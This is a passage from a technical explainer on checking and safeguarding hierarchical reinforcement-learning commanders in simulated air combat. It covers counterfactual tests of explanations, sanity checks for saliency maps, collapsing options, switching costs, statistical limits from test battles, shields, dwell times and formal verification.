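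A choice can also be bad in one state but reasonable given what the commander observed. Suppose defend would have been better only because of a third opponent that the commander can't observe. To judge the commander fairly, the inspector should repeat the test from many saved states with nearly the same observation and average the results. If attack is best on average, the problem is the missing input, not the rule the commander learned.

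### Changing the inputs behind an explanation

The same approach works for explanations. If the commander picked defend because the second opponent was close, moving that opponent away in the recorded observation should make defend less likely.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automate this check. In their system, a language model drafts an explanation of what an agent did in Crafter, a survival game, and divides the draft into separate claims. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests on the agent. For example, if a draft claims that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, the system can remove the iron from the game state and rerun the agent's policy. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system counts the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. If the action changes as predicted, the system counts the claim as corroborated. If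 the test is invalid or ambiguous, the claim remains inconclusive.

To measure the benefit of the checks, Kim and colleagues had another language model use each explanation to predict the agent's actions in edited situations, then compared the predictions with the agent's actual actions. The predictions were right 46% of the time with the checks and 17% without them. When the model that wrote the explanation reflected on its own draft instead of testing it, the figure was 18%. The unchecked explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.90 for informativeness, so high scores on these measures did not indicate accuracy. The 46% is not the share of true statements, because the evaluating model also makes mistakes, and the predictions may be easier for some explanations than for others.

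A claim can fail such a test and still be partly true. Suppose the commander picks defend if either the second opponent is close or the nearest one is pointing at the aircraft. When both conditions hold, changing only one leaves the choice the same, even though both matter. The inspector should therefore change them together as well as separately, and record the probabilities as well as the choice.

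According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and check that the agent performs much worse. As a control, they can also remove the other inputs, which should make little difference. For the commander, the inspector could move the second opponent by 3 km in 200 recorded decisions, then move the friendly aircraft by 3 km instead. If the first edit changes 120 choices and the second changes 110, the choices depend on the friendly aircraft almost as much as on the opponent, and an explanation that mentions only the opponent is misleading.

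### How convincing explanations fail

Atrey and colleagues show that researchers seldom run such tests. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. One untestable claim was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues ran a test with the game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. But when they moved the gap sideways, the strength of the highlighting changed with the gap's position.

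In Amidar, a maze game, the map strongly highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score to random numbers reduced the agent's rewards, so the score affected its behaviour, but the highlighting stayed almost the same. The map therefore didn't show which changes would harm the agent's performance. Measurements also showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly the map highlighted it, although enemies had seemed to stand out more when they came close.

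Atrey and colleagues also warn about edits that change more than intended. If an inspector moves the second opponent so close that it becomes the nearest, the control policy's target changes too, and either change could explain any difference in what happens next. They add that repeated edits work poorly on agents with memory, so for the two-dimensional commanders it is safer to edit one decision at a time and restore the original memory before each test.

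An explanation method can also produce convincing results that hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the saliency maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, while those from simple gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, did. The team also retrained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some methods still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures similar to some of the maps.

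For the first of these checks, an inspector computes attribution scores for the trained commander network and for a copy with random weights, which takes a few minutes. If the scores are similar, they reflect the inputs rather than what the commander learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that this result depends on the data. When the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the correct answer, Guided Backpropagation also passed, so it is better to test a method on decisions like the ones it will explain.

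### New opponents, team sizes and sensor noise

A name or an explanation that holds in three-against-three battles may fail elsewhere, as the fleeing fight policy shows. The inspector should repeat the tests in settings that differ from training. Comparing win rates isn't enough, because the commander may keep winning while the conditions behind its choices change.

Selmonaj and colleagues varied the conditions for their May 2025 commander but reported only the results of the battles. The commander won more than half of the battles with two to five aircraft a side. When two aircraft faced four, or three faced five, wins, losses and draws were about equally common. Most battles with 10 or 15 a side were draws. The commander rarely lost to opponents that only fled. The other tests would be worth repeating in these settings, especially in the uneven battles, because that is where the fleeing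 occurred.

In their three-dimensional study, Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that fixed control policies may adapt poorly to new situations. They have also connected their trained aircraft to VR-Forces, a commercial defence simulator, but all their reported results come from their own simulator. Repeating the tests in VR-Forces would show whether the findings depend on details of one simulator.

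Sensor noise is another important condition to test, because the May 2025 system assumes perfect information. Suppose a commander picks defend whenever the second opponent is within 4 km, and attack otherwise. Suppose also that the opponent stays at 4.05 km, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 100 metres. The reading falls below 4 km in 31% of decisions. If the errors are independent, the commander switches at 43% of decision points, or nearly three times per second, although nothing in the battle has changed. Real sensor errors often last longer than one reading, which would reduce the number of switches but make each wrong choice last longer.

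### Options that stop being useful

An option can remain available while contributing nothing. This happens most often in systems that learn their own options, such as option-critic. One option may end up controlling every step, or the system may switch options at every step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so maximizing return alone does not encourage long options. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) reports that the options in option-critic often shrink to a single step.

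Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, found a more basic problem. If the stopping rule and the commander use the same value estimates, the rule ends the option at every step, which makes it useless. They also found that in about three-fifths of states, a typical option's control policy had settled on the first action that looked good and never tried another, a fault they call "policy necrosis". When they restored exploration, a single option could solve the task.

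Adding options had still improved performance. The individual options were no better, but the chance that all of them failed in the same state fell from 59% to 4%. A higher win rate with more options therefore doesn't show that each option has a distinct role.

The number of active options can also be smaller than the design suggests. In *Temporal-adaptive Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Yu (2020) built an upper level that guides the lower one with four numbers. In a key-collecting game, two of the four stayed near zero. Zhou and Yu consider this an advantage because the system had discarded unnecessary numbers.

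The IDSIA design avoids some of these problems. Each control policy has its own reward, and the policies stay frozen while the commander trains, so they can't merge. The commander can still neglect an option or switch at almost every decision point. The first would show up in the log as extreme activation frequencies, and the second as very short runs.

An option that is rarely used may still be important. The three-dimensional commanders pick defend in only 4% to 7% of decisions, but those may be the most dangerous moments. An inspector can test whether defend matters by removing it, letting the commander choose between the other two options, and comparing the results. Forced-option tests can also reveal duplicates. If attack and engage lead to nearly the same flight path from most saved states, they are the same behaviour under different names.

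### Charging for a switch

The usual remedy for constant switching is a deliberation cost, η, which the system pays whenever an option ends. An option ω in state s should then stop only if choosing again is better by more than this cost:

$$V(s) - Q(s,\omega) > \eta$$

Here V(s) is the expected return from choosing again, and Q(s, ω) is the expected return from continuing. If continuing is worth 1.0 and the cost is 0.2, the system keeps the option when choosing again is worth 1.15 and ends it when choosing again is worth 1.3.

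*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) reports that options lasted longer with this cost and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had a real decision to make. A fixed cost may be too high in some situations and too low in others, so *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) learns a separate cost for each state-option pair.

A penalty for switching would give an air-combat operator a steadier display, but it can endanger the aircraft by delaying an urgent switch. The three-dimensional commander's penalty for a lost aircraft is 5. Ignoring discounting, a switching penalty of 0.2 would make it accept up to four percentage points of additional risk of loss before it switched from attack to defend.

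### How much 1,000 battles can rule out

Suppose an inspector defines a bad switch, such as picking attack with two opponents close behind, and finds none in 1,000 independent battles. If the true share of battles with a bad switch is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The largest p that still gives at least a 5% chance is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

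$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

If an inspector runs 1,000 battles and sees no bad switch, the commander could still make one in about 0.3% of battles. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of battles, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 battles without a bad switch. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an inspector would have a 37% chance of seeing no bad switch in 1,000 battles.

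As with activation frequencies, the calculation has to use the number of battles. Dividing by 150,000 decisions instead would give a misleading limit of 0.002% per decision.

The 0.3% limit also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad switch. If the inspector detects only half of the battles that contain one, the limit doubles to 0.6%. The limit also applies only to battles like those in the test, so a thousand battles of three against three give no limit for battles of five against one.

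An inspector can find failures faster with a search method such as adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm looks for likely sequences of events that end in failure. Researchers have applied this method to aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The battles an inspector finds this way are useful for repairs, but they are not a random sample, so the inspector can't use them to estimate how often failures occur.

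### Rules that block a switch

Because testing can't exclude rare failures, designers can add a safeguard that acts while the system is running. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) call this safeguard a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action the agent has chosen. They construct the shield automatically from a formal safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model.

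A shield on the commander might forbid a switch to attack when two opponents are close behind, and pick the most probable remaining option instead. The danger may remain, because the defend policy could still fly towards the opponent it doesn't observe. To prevent shots whichever option the commander picks, the shield has to block the command to fire.

Because every action in a fight may carry some risk, Jansen and colleagues (2020) proposed shields that compare each action with the safest one available. If the safest action has a 90% chance of survival and the threshold is 0.8, the shield allows any action with at least a 72% chance (0.8 × 90%). These chances come from a model of how the environment behaves, which grows so quickly that the method looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The model would be less accurate against an opponent that learns or changes its tactics.

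### Minimum times between switches

A simpler rule forbids a new switch for some time after the last one. Control engineers call this waiting period a dwell time. They use it because switching quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, and the same reason applies here. Hespanha and Morse proved in 1999 that, for a broad class of systems, switching among stable controllers is safe if it is slow enough on average. Their proof needs equations for each controlled system, which nobody has for neural control policies in a dogfight, so an inspector would have to find a suitable minimum time by testing.

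A minimum of one second between switches would reduce the flickering in the sensor-noise example from nearly three switches per second to at most one. But it could keep an aircraft in the attack policy just as it enters an enemy's firing zone. Allowing immediate switches to the defend policy would avoid this, if that policy works in that situation.

Another solution is to use a different threshold for each direction, for example switching to defend at 4 km and back to attack only at 4.5 km. Small measurement errors then rarely cause a switch back. The commander didn't train with any of these rules, and they will lead it into situations it hasn't encountered, so the inspector has to repeat the earlier tests after adding a rule.

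### Proving properties of small commanders

Formal verification also covers inputs that never came up in a test. The best-known example from aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Like the commander, it chooses among named instructions. There are five, including "strong left" and "clear of conflict". Researchers built an experimental version from 45 neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex method to prove properties of these networks, for example that they never advise a turn in certain situations where none is needed. Some of the proofs took many hours.

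The three-dimensional commander has more than twice as many hidden units, many more inputs and an attention module. It also uses tanh, a smooth function, while Reluplex works only for networks made of straight-line pieces. Newer tools can handle tanh and much larger networks, but their results on the largest networks usually cover only small changes around one input. A useful proof about a commander has to cover a wide range of distances, angles and speeds at once, which is much harder. Memory makes this harder still, because the proof must then cover every history that could have led to the present situation.

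A small decision tree is much easier to verify than a neural network, because an inspector can go through its leaves one by one. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree extracted with VIPER never loses a simplified version of Pong. Such a proof would cover the commander only if the tree replaced the commander's network.

If a commander samples its options, the inspector can prove only that the probability of attack stays below some limit, because the network gives every option at least a small probability. Even a limit of 1% may be too high. If the dangerous situation lasts ten seconds and the commander makes 65 decisions in that time, it could have up to a 48% chance of picking attack at least once. Always taking the most probable option removes this problem, but it may also change how well the commander fights.

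These proofs cover only the choice of option. To prove that an aircraft stays safe, the inspector would also have to model its flight, the control policies and everything an opponent might do.
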